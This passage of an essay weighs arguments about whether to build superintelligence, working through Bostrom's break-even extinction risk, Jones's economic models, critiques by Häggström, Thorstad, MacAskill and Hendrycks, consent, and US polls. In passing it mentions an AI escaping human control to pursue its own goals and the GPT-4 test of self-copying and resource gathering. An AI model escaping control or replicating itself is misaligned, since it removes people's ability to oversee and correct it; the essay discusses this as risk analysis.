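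*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two possible reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, the view that people who cannot give precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight because they are worse, as Buchak's approach does.

People who are averse to ambiguity but have a range of probabilities can use a milder rule than maximin, called gamma-maximin, which judges each option by its lowest expected value within the range. If the chance of extinction is between 0.38% and 50%, the lowest expected value of building is 700 years, so the rule favours building. It favours never building only if the range extends above about 97%. People who accept Bostrom's figures and oppose building because the odds are unknown must therefore believe that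 extinction could be almost certain.

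## Calculating expected value for people alive today

Bostrom derives the 97% break-even risk by applying the expected-value rule to years of life. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice, so his calculation leaves out future generations.

### Deriving the break-even risk

Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone as soon as it is launched.

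1. If people never build it, they live for another 40 years on average.
2. If they build it, they have a 1 − *x* chance of 1,400 years and an *x* chance of 0 years, so the expected value is (1 − *x*) × 1,400.
3. Building is better if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40.
4. Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%.

At a 98% chance of extinction, for example, building gives an expected 28 years, and never building is better.

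Bostrom also gives a general form, which allows for life becoming better as well as longer:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

- *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- *q*₀ is the quality of a year of life now.
- *q*₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

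If the yearly chance of dying stays at *m*, people live another 1/*m* years on average. Never building is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and success is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. Building is better if (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, and rearranging gives the formula.

Bostrom calculates the break-even risk for two sizes of benefit. In the smaller case, success adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because medicine still cannot stop ageing.

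| Quality of life after success | Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Quality matters a great deal only when the extra years are few, and better health alone might not raise it much. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He uses it to show that old people value staying alive, but it also implies that those patients valued a year in their current state at 11/12 or more of a healthy year. For them, *q*₁/*q*₀ would be at most about 1.09, which would raise the 33% in the table only to about 39%. Superintelligence would have to improve much more than health to make life twice as good.

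The *x* in the formula covers only death. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone. He concludes that people could accept an even higher chance of building such a system, perhaps up to 100%. That conclusion assumes the survivors' lives would be worth living.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Hunt and Yampolskiy compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A roulette player who puts the gun down can expect a normal life, but Bostrom objects that humanity has no such safe option, because everyone now alive will eventually die anyway. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, the patient will probably live several more months, but the small risk of dying each day adds up over time. Surgery brings a much higher risk of dying that day, but also the hope of many healthy years. Whether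 to operate depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much they value later years and whether a better surgeon might become available.

The comparisons to surgery and to Russian roulette are mathematically the same. If surviving one pull of the trigger brought 1,400 years of life, Bostrom's calculation would favour playing even with five bullets in six chambers, since 1/6 × 1,400 is about 233 years. Surgery is sensible and roulette senseless because they differ in what survivors gain and in what happens to people who refuse.

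Bostrom is right that refusing is not safe for individuals. But the heart patient in his analogy has months to live, whereas the average person has 40 years. The average person's situation is closer to that of a healthy 33-year-old considering an experimental operation against ageing that no surgeon has ever performed. Some people would still accept, but the choice is much less obvious. Surgeons can also tell a heart patient how often the operation has killed people, and there is no such record for superintelligence. Although every individual will die, humanity is not terminally ill, so the comparison works only for someone who takes a person-affecting view.

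### If later years are worth less

The basic calculation treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it this way. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, although the expected number of years is the same either way.

One explanation is that each extra year is worth less than the one before. Health economists have estimated that the value of a lifespan is roughly proportional to the number of years raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and Bostrom uses 0.74. With his exponent, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 (35^0.74 ≈ 14), so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 93%. Someone with these values would refuse the coin flip but would still accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which seems reckless. The estimates may not apply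 to such large gains, because economists have not been able to observe people choosing between lives of 40 and 1,400 years.

A second explanation is that people care less about what happens to them in the distant future. Bostrom uses a discount rate of 3% a year, which has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of dying. The 40 years then count as 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18, and the 1,400 years count as 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33. The break-even risk falls to about 44%.

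Discounting matters so much because it limits what a long life can be worth. At a 3% annual rate, an infinite life counts as only 33.3 years (1/0.03), and the break-even risk cannot exceed about 45%. Making life twice as good would raise that limit to 72%, so for people who discount the future, quality of life matters more than additional centuries.

Buchak's rule also lowers the break-even risk, but it does so by giving extra weight to the worse outcome, without changing the value of either outcome. Squaring the chance of success to add this weight lowers the break-even risk to about 83%. People can make several of these adjustments at once. The table applies them to Bostrom's figures, with quality of life unchanged.

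| How people value years | Success brings 1,400 years | The same, with the chance of success squared | Success brings 60 years | The same, with the chance of success squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 83% | 33% | 18% |
| Extra years are worth less | 93% | 73% | 26% | 14% |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| Both | 35% | 19% | 11% | 6% |

Each adjustment is defensible, and together they lower the break-even risk from 97% to 19%, or to 6% if success adds only 20 years. Irving's estimate of a 50% chance of extinction is below the unadjusted figure but far above both adjusted ones.

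### Weighing extinction against economic growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) begins with wealth instead of lifespan. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a small chance of human extinction. A planner who wants the best expected outcome for everyone has to decide how many years to use it.

To compare the two effects, Jones needs a value for a year of life. The choices Americans make between money and safety imply a value of about $250,000, roughly six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. If AI brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the planner uses the AI. At 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and the planner never starts using it. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the example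 shows how much the answer depends on them.

The planner eventually stops, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. At a 1% yearly risk, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds as much value as the one before when γ is 1, half as much when γ is 2, and a quarter as much when γ is 3.

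| γ | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 2, for example, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year at today's average is worth 6, and unlimited wealth could raise that only to 7, so people would be risking 6 units of value to gain at most 1.

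This is also why richer societies should accept less risk. With γ at 2, the average American today should accept a yearly risk of up to about 1.7% in return for 10% growth. Someone twice as rich should accept only 0.8%, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra money, while someone half as rich should accept 4%. For the same reason, Jones expects people in poor countries to be more willing to take the risk.

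### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, as in Bostrom's, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10% a year or causes a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. It may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the break-even risk in each case.

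| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk. It would raise the value of a year from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of 1/7, or about 14%, except that ordinary growth would have supplied half of that gain anyway. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and many economists assume that γ is above 1.

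Halving the death rate has a much larger effect because, as Jones puts it, extinction and ordinary deaths are "in the same units". Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, but a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. If people do not discount the future, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of up to 50% (1 − 100/200). Bostrom's 97% comes from the same arithmetic. Jones's figures are lower mainly because he discounts future years at 1%, which reduces the 50% to 25%. Faster growth adds a few percentage points.

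So the case for accepting a high chance of extinction depends almost entirely on whether medical advances from superintelligence would extend lives beyond what ordinary research and less capable AI could achieve. Unless γ is close to 1, it makes little difference to the decision whether the economy grows by 10% a year or becomes infinitely productive. If ordinary research and less capable AI could supply most of the cures, superintelligence would mainly add wealth, which on Jones's figures is worth a risk of only a few per cent.

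People may also be able to pay for a lower risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk at the International Monetary Fund, Jones (2025) draws on another of his papers, on how much to spend to reduce the existential risk from AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* values preventing one American death at about $10 million, which suggests that the amount could be large. At that value, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about $100,000 to each person, or two and a half years of consumption, and a cut of a tenth of a point would be worth $10,000.

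This is a rough upper estimate, because people cannot pay for large reductions in danger at the same rate as for small ones. The spending also has to reduce the danger, and if no test can show whether safety research has made a system less dangerous, nobody can say how many percentage points of risk a given budget would remove. Still, even counting only people alive today, the calculation supports large spending on safety, including for those who want to build superintelligence.

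### Does everything depend on the 1,400 years?

Many critics of Bostrom's paper object that its result comes from the 1,400-year figure. In an online discussion, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the danger is high. In the paper, he calls it conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents or let people copy their minds into computers.

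The exact number matters less than it seems. If success brought 700 years, the break-even risk would still be 94%. With Amodei's 150-year lifespan, which would leave people alive today with about 117 more years on average, it would be 66%. Other assumptions matter more:

- **Who benefits.** Bostrom assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, the average after success would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. If only one in a hundred did, it would be 25%. One commenter imagines that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires benefit, which would add a few hours to the average life and justify almost no risk.
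- **How bad failure is.** Several commenters worry about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. If failure brought 1,400 years that were as bad as ordinary years are good, the break-even risk would fall to about 49%.
- **What happens without superintelligence.** If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 200, the break-even risk would be 86%. Another commenter complains that Bostrom models such a breakthrough but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to build more slowly.

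The assumption about who benefits looks the most doubtful. Superintelligence could discover a treatment for ageing without making it available to eight billion people, but the calculation holds only if the average person receives it.

### Is life expectancy the right thing to measure?

Suppose a government could kill 97% of the population and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42 (0.03 × 1,400), so this would be justified if only the average mattered. One commenter on Bostrom's paper argues that nearly everyone would find it horrifying, and that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

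Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. The killing would also leave some people with 1,400 years of life and others with none, whereas extinction would affect everyone equally.

These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but accepting them means accepting that life expectancy leaves out things that matter. Jones acknowledges a similar limitation in his own models, which treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could justify accepting less risk than his models imply.

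The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that people do not want such gambles. He predicts that ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of Bostrom could reply that people are confused about what they want. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he does not favour a paternalism that would accept a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people longer lives.

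Häggström is making a prediction, not reporting survey results, and people regularly accept small chances of death for much smaller rewards. On Bostrom's basic figures, a 1% chance of extinction shortens the average person's expected life by less than five months. But someone could refuse that risk without being confused, because they may not want to live for centuries or may care about things other than years of life, such as whether humanity continues. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, and suggests that wanting more time for one's children and wanting help soon for one's ageing parents roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this still covers only people alive today.

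### What Bostrom says the model is for

Bostrom generally answers his critics by saying that he is examining one consideration at a time. He says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more complicated view, and that its implications are therefore worth knowing. He also says in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

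Häggström calls the paper's restriction to people alive today "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future generations for later. He has a point about the presentation, since Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view, and ends by advising a quick move towards advanced AI followed by readiness to slow down. But Bostrom's priorities don't affect whether his arithmetic is right, and readers can add the missing condition themselves.

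### How large the benefit has to be

People who cannot estimate the danger can use the formula in reverse to find how many years superintelligence would have to add to justify a given chance *x* of extinction. If all years count equally, it would have to add 40 × *x*/(1 − *x*) years.

| Chance of extinction | Extra years of life needed on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 40 |
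| 90% | 360 |

A superintelligence that prevented most cancer and heart disease might well add more than 4.4 years to the average life, so anyone who accepts this way of counting could favour building it despite a 10% chance of killing everyone. With a 3% discount rate, the gain would have to be about 11 years. Under the expected-value rule, then, the lack of a safety proof does not by itself rule out building. But to justify a 50% risk, superintelligence would have to double the time people have left, and with the 3% discount no number of extra years would be enough unless life also became better. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would bring benefits on that scale.

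## Deciding whose interests and whose consent count

Unlike the person-affecting view, the impersonal view also counts possible future people, including those whose existence depends on present choices. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, so people who hold this view usually accept a far lower risk than the 97% that Bostrom calculates would be acceptable for people alive now. But the view does not imply that superintelligence should never exist.

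### Future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, so if 10 billion people could live around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. He estimated that about 100 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

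Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of 10 million years uses up 1% of a billion-year future, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing that whole future. He therefore argued that someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a 50-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than one in 20 million (50 divided by a billion), ignoring any other dangers during the wait.

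On a person-affecting view, a 50-year delay is very bad, because most people alive today would die before it ended. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that people who take this view have more reason to hurry than those who don't, and in his 2026 paper he works out the person-affecting side of that disagreement.

The huge numbers also make the impersonal argument awkward to use, because nobody could live by the calculations it requires. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström imagines an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Counting only the 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. Counting the 10¹⁶ people who Bostrom thinks could live on Earth in the future, it is 10 billion. Bostrom's estimates for a humanity that spreads through space are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing everyone would mean trillions of expected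 deaths. Häggström guesses that crossing a street has a higher chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

Whether future generations count makes a large difference to this decision, although Häggström now considers them an impractical detour, since AI may kill everyone alive today. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's figures for the living but still thinks a 50% chance of extinction is too high needs another reason to object, and the loss of all later generations is an obvious one.

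### Why the same view can condemn never building

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If people need superintelligence to achieve most of that potential, a permanent ban is itself an existential catastrophe.

Suppose humanity could achieve a share *n* of the future's value without superintelligence, and all of it if it built superintelligence successfully. Building at once has an expected value of 1 − *x*, where *x* is the chance of extinction. Never building has a value of *n*. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − *n*.

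| Share of the future's value possible without superintelligence | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

People who count future generations and want a permanent ban even at a 1% risk must believe that humanity could achieve at least 99% of its potential without superintelligence. That is possible, because over a billion years even very slow ordinary research could discover nearly everything, as long as humanity did not go extinct first. But if humanity could achieve only a small share of its potential without superintelligence, the impersonal view, which counts future generations, favours building it later and more safely. If people then had to choose between building now and never building, this view would favour building now even at a high risk.

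Value might also have a ceiling, so that a trillion happy planets are not a trillion times better than one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-authors, discusses this idea using an imagined future in which 100 billion people live free and happy lives, without war or environmental destruction. Common sense suggests that we should not give up this future for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of extinction, however good the other outcome. If value does have a ceiling, a world without superintelligence might come close to it, and a ban would lose much less. MacAskill and his co-authors are not convinced that there is a ceiling, partly because the right choice today would then depend on how well ancient or alien civilisations had lived.

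### If humanity is likely to die out anyway

The philosopher David Thorstad raises another challenge to Bostrom's argument in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who want to protect the distant future also think humanity is in great danger. Thorstad argues that this belief weakens the case for protecting the distant future.

His simplest model assumes that humanity faces the same chance *r* of extinction in every century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 999*v* if *r* is 0.1% and 4*v* if *r* is 20%.

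Suppose people cut this century's danger by a fraction *f* and leave later dangers unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the expected future, which totals *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving the danger is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Half a century for billions of people is a great deal, but far less than 10 million years.

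Thorstad finds that the distant future regains its enormous importance only if the danger is high now and soon falls very low, an idea known as the time of perils. Suppose the danger is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Cutting this century's danger by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

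Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, but he says they give few details of how. A better argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety, until the danger almost disappears. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the main cause of the danger, when the main cause is new technology. He also points out that governments may spend far less on safety than the model recommends.

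Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that superintelligence itself ends the dangerous period, which is the most important possibility for this decision. Suppose humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction per century without superintelligence and a 0.01% chance after a successful launch. It can then expect 99 more centuries without superintelligence and 9,999 after a successful launch. Building it and never building it therefore give the same expected number of centuries if the launch carries a 99% risk of extinction (1 − 99/9,999). This applies Bostrom's calculation for individuals to the species. If superintelligence would not reduce later dangers, a successful launch adds no centuries, and only an improvement in how people live could justify any risk.

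People who justify extreme caution by pointing to a billion-year future have to explain how humanity will survive that long. If their answer is that a safe superintelligence will protect it, they have an argument for waiting until one is possible, and a strong argument against a permanent ban.

### Survival is not the only thing that matters

MacAskill and his co-authors object to treating survival as the sole goal. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, they imagine a 1% chance that terrorists use bioweapons to kill everyone, which a world government could reduce to zero. But the government would also be more authoritarian and would make the future 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future would then be 95% of what it could be, compared with 99% if the government were never formed. Anyone who only tries to prevent extinction would choose the government even though it is the worse option.

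A permanent ban on superintelligence might involve a similar sacrifice. If enforcing it required worldwide surveillance that made the whole future 5% less valuable, the ban would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. A temporary ban would sacrifice far less, provided the surveillance ended with it.

The same paper warns that superintelligence could also make bad institutions permanent. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but an AI system can make exact copies of itself and check that their goals have not changed. A dictator could use such a system to enforce a constitution forever. Humanity would survive and the AI would do exactly what its owner wanted, yet the outcome could be terrible, so a table with only one column for success and one for failure would hide this case.

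Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually move towards the best possible one, in which case survival would be nearly all that mattered. But it is hard to be confident that all good futures would lead to the same outcome, because a dictator with no interest in morality could avoid ever hearing the arguments for change.

### Would AI successors count?

A superintelligence that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid that did the same, might go on to build a civilisation of its own. Some supporters of faster development argue that if AI systems can have valuable lives, the future could still be valuable after human extinction. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing for all beings that can feel, would have no reason to care whether those beings were human. On this argument, people who want to delay AI for the sake of the distant future are relying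 on a preference for their own species.

Under this argument, extinction would still be a harm, because it would kill the 8.2 billion people alive today. But the vast number of people who might live in the future would not count. The decision would then depend only on what the living stand to gain and lose, and a moderate risk may be worth taking.

The strength of this argument depends on how valuable the successors' lives would be. Suppose a future run by AI systems would be worth half as much as one shaped by people. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of 5 million years instead of 10 million, so the case for waiting would hardly change. The argument succeeds only if the AI future would be, on average, at least very nearly as good as the human one.

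AI systems may not be conscious, in which case a civilisation made up of them would contain no wellbeing. A system that escaped human control would also pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and these might have nothing to do with anyone's happiness, including that of other machines. But AI systems might be capable of much greater happiness than people, and there could be far more of them. Nobody has good evidence about which is more likely. This uncertainty gives even a utilitarian who grants humans no special weight a reason to delay superintelligence and study the question first, because a few decades of research are a tiny fraction of a future that could last a billion years, and extinction cannot be undone.

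Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, attacks the reasoning itself in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He argues that if AI systems could turn electricity into pleasure more efficiently than people can, utilitarians would have to give them all the resources. He cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that describes a compromise in which such systems get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Hendrycks thinks even this compromise shows that utilitarians would choose the AI systems over humans if they could not protect both.

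Hendrycks also thinks the danger is practical. He describes a case in which the public votes to keep AI systems under human control, and utilitarians at an AI company release them anyway because they believe the systems would govern better. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. He wants the government to treat such people as an insider threat.

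The evidence for this is thin. Critch's figure is one person's estimate, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the influential employees he names would endorse extinction. Many people with utilitarian sympathies are among those most worried about extinction. Hendrycks's philosophical argument is mainly that utilitarianism has a conclusion most people find appalling. This is a reason to doubt utilitarianism, but it doesn't refute it. Still, he is right that a company's employees have no authority to settle this question for everyone else.

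Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, under which people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. Under this theory, a parent has good reason to put their child before a stranger, and humanity has good reason not to let machines replace it. But the theory does not settle whether to build superintelligence. Someone who cares most about an ailing mother might want to build it soon, while someone who cares most about a newborn might want to wait.

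### Old and young, rich and poor

Interests differ even among people alive today. Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and sick also have less time to wait for a safer version.

The table below applies his formula to four imaginary people. The first column of results assumes that success adds only 20 years to each person's life, and the second that it brings everyone 1,400 years.

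| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years | Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 | 8 | 71% | 99% |
| Aged 40 | 40 | 33% | 97% |
| Aged 20 | 60 | 25% | 96% |
| Aged 40 and poor, whose life would become twice as good | 40 | 67% | 99% |

If the benefits are modest, the 80-year-old could accept nearly three times as much risk as the 20-year-old. If they are enormous, everyone could accept a very high risk, but people would still disagree about timing, because the 80-year-old would probably die during a ten-year delay, while the 20-year-old would almost certainly survive it and might then get a safer system.

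Bostrom argues that having younger populations does not give poor countries a reason to wait, because it does not offset their shorter lives. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The difference in average remaining years is much smaller, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left. His argument assumes that the poor would receive the benefits. If new treatments went to rich countries first, poor people would share the danger from the start but might wait decades to be treated.

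### Giving priority to the worse off

Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Suppose that launching early would give a sick person five more years of life in expectation and cost a healthy person six. If all years count equally, it is better to wait. If the sick person's years count one and a half times as much, it is better to launch early, because the gain is worth 7.5 years and the loss only six. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off generally favours earlier development.

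That depends on who is worse off, and he considers several answers:

- **Those with the fewest years left.** This gives more weight to the old and favours an earlier launch.
- **Those who have lived the fewest years so far.** This gives more weight to the young and favours a later one. Bostrom rejects it with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The child does not seem to have a stronger claim just for being younger.
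- **Those whose whole lives will be shortest.** In rich countries, Bostrom thinks these are people now aged around 80. Today's children can expect decades of medical progress, and people of 100 have already lived longer than most children will. This too favours an earlier launch there, though he is unsure about poor countries, where many infants die.

A fourth answer, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, points strongly the other way. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but years after that add little. Superintelligence then has much less to offer, apart from making life better. Suppose a 20-year-old can expect to live 47 of the 50 years before turning 70, allowing for the chance of an early death. A successful superintelligence could add at most three years that count, so the break-even risk is only 6% (1 − 47/50). The young would also get priority over the old, who have already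 had their 70 years.

Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the problems that usually come with it. Extra years at 85 often bring pain, loneliness and declining abilities, so many people understandably see little value in them. If medicine restored the health of a 25-year-old, there would be no obvious reason for life to lose its value at 70. This reply is convincing against the claim that later years are worth little, but less convincing against a claim about fairness. An 80-year-old might have good reason to want another thousand years but no right to risk a ten-year-old's life to get them.

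### Why asking everyone amounts to a ban

The calculations so far weigh one person's gains against another's losses without considering whether either person consents. Häggström criticises Bostrom for writing "not a word about consent" and calls the omission elitist.

Häggström's own argument compares a taxi driver to the head of an AI company who is deciding whether to release a new model. In his example, you are in the back of the taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. In the AI case, nobody knows the probability, billions of lives are at stake, and the company has not asked for permission. He thinks all three differences mean that the company should be even more careful than the driver.

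However, the benefit in this example is trivial. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, some families would tell the driver to jump. That case is closer to the choice Bostrom describes. But the passengers might well disagree, and the driver would still have no right to decide for them.

Developers have rarely asked for the consent of the people they put at risk. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead, though a 1946 report on the problem still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on its GPT-4 model. The company judged that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that further research was needed, and released the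 model.

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Extending this rule to superintelligence would give more than eight billion people a veto, and at least one would surely use it. The same rule would have stopped most of the large projects that made people richer. But without a veto, people cannot opt out, and Sven Ove Hansson argues that it is then wrong to speak of informed consent.

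A universal veto also protects only those who prefer things as they are. A dying patient who wants superintelligence could not veto a ban on it. One could reply that people need others' permission to endanger them, but not to decline to help them. That is a better defense of a company that chooses not to build superintelligence than of a government that stops others from building it.

Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would go too far. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In 2025 he wrote that no such elections existed. Even if they were held, an election in one country could not authorise a risk to all the others, and children, who have the most years to lose, would have no vote.

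### How much danger would people accept?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson set his own at 2%, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity and AI might help it survive them.

This 2% is the most risk Aaronson would accept, and it equals his separate estimate of the danger. In *On being wrong about AI*, he explains half-jokingly that he got the estimate by taking the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends would consider sane, and 0.1%, which his other friends would (√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.02).

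The danger a group can accept depends on its voting rule as well as on its members' Faust parameters, the limits on the danger each would accept. Suppose five people have limits of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. If all five must agree, the group can accept no danger, because the most cautious person decides. If a majority is enough, the group can accept a danger of 1%, the middle limit, because three of the five would accept it. Requiring the consent of everyone in the world would therefore select the lowest limit anyone holds.

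Häggström points out that such a limit has the problem Vredenburgh describes, that small risks add up when people judge each model separately. If 2% is acceptable for one model, a company could claim the same 2% for the next, and so could its rivals. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%). Keeping the total risk from 35 releases below 2% would require each one to stay below about 0.06%. The risks may not be independent, since a harmless release can teach developers something about the next.

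### What the polls show

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the world's population for its Faust parameter, but pollsters have asked Americans simpler questions. The most useful recent poll on policy is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which gave likely voters a series of choices between two approaches, along with a counterargument to regulation. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) asked about the pace of AI in general. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* and a poll reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* asked about more advanced systems.

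| Source | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory safety and security standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| The same poll | The same voters | Mandatory standards, or no regulation? | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, too slowly 2%, about right 19%, not sure 16% |
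| Future of Life Institute | US adults | How likely is advanced AI to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards? | Two-thirds put the chance at 61% or more |
| Transformer | The American public | Should anyone ever develop superhuman AI? | 30% say never |

These results are compatible with the poll in which 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, even though only 21% choose a ban here. The answers fit together if most Americans want a condition on development and only a minority want a permanent ban. "More powerful systems" could mean next year's chatbot, and a voter might well want standards for that and a halt on superintelligence. Some voters may also think of a demonstration of safety as one of the standards.

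The polls also don't show how many people would still support "not until it is safe" if they knew that this might mean "never", or that a ban might deprive them of a cure.

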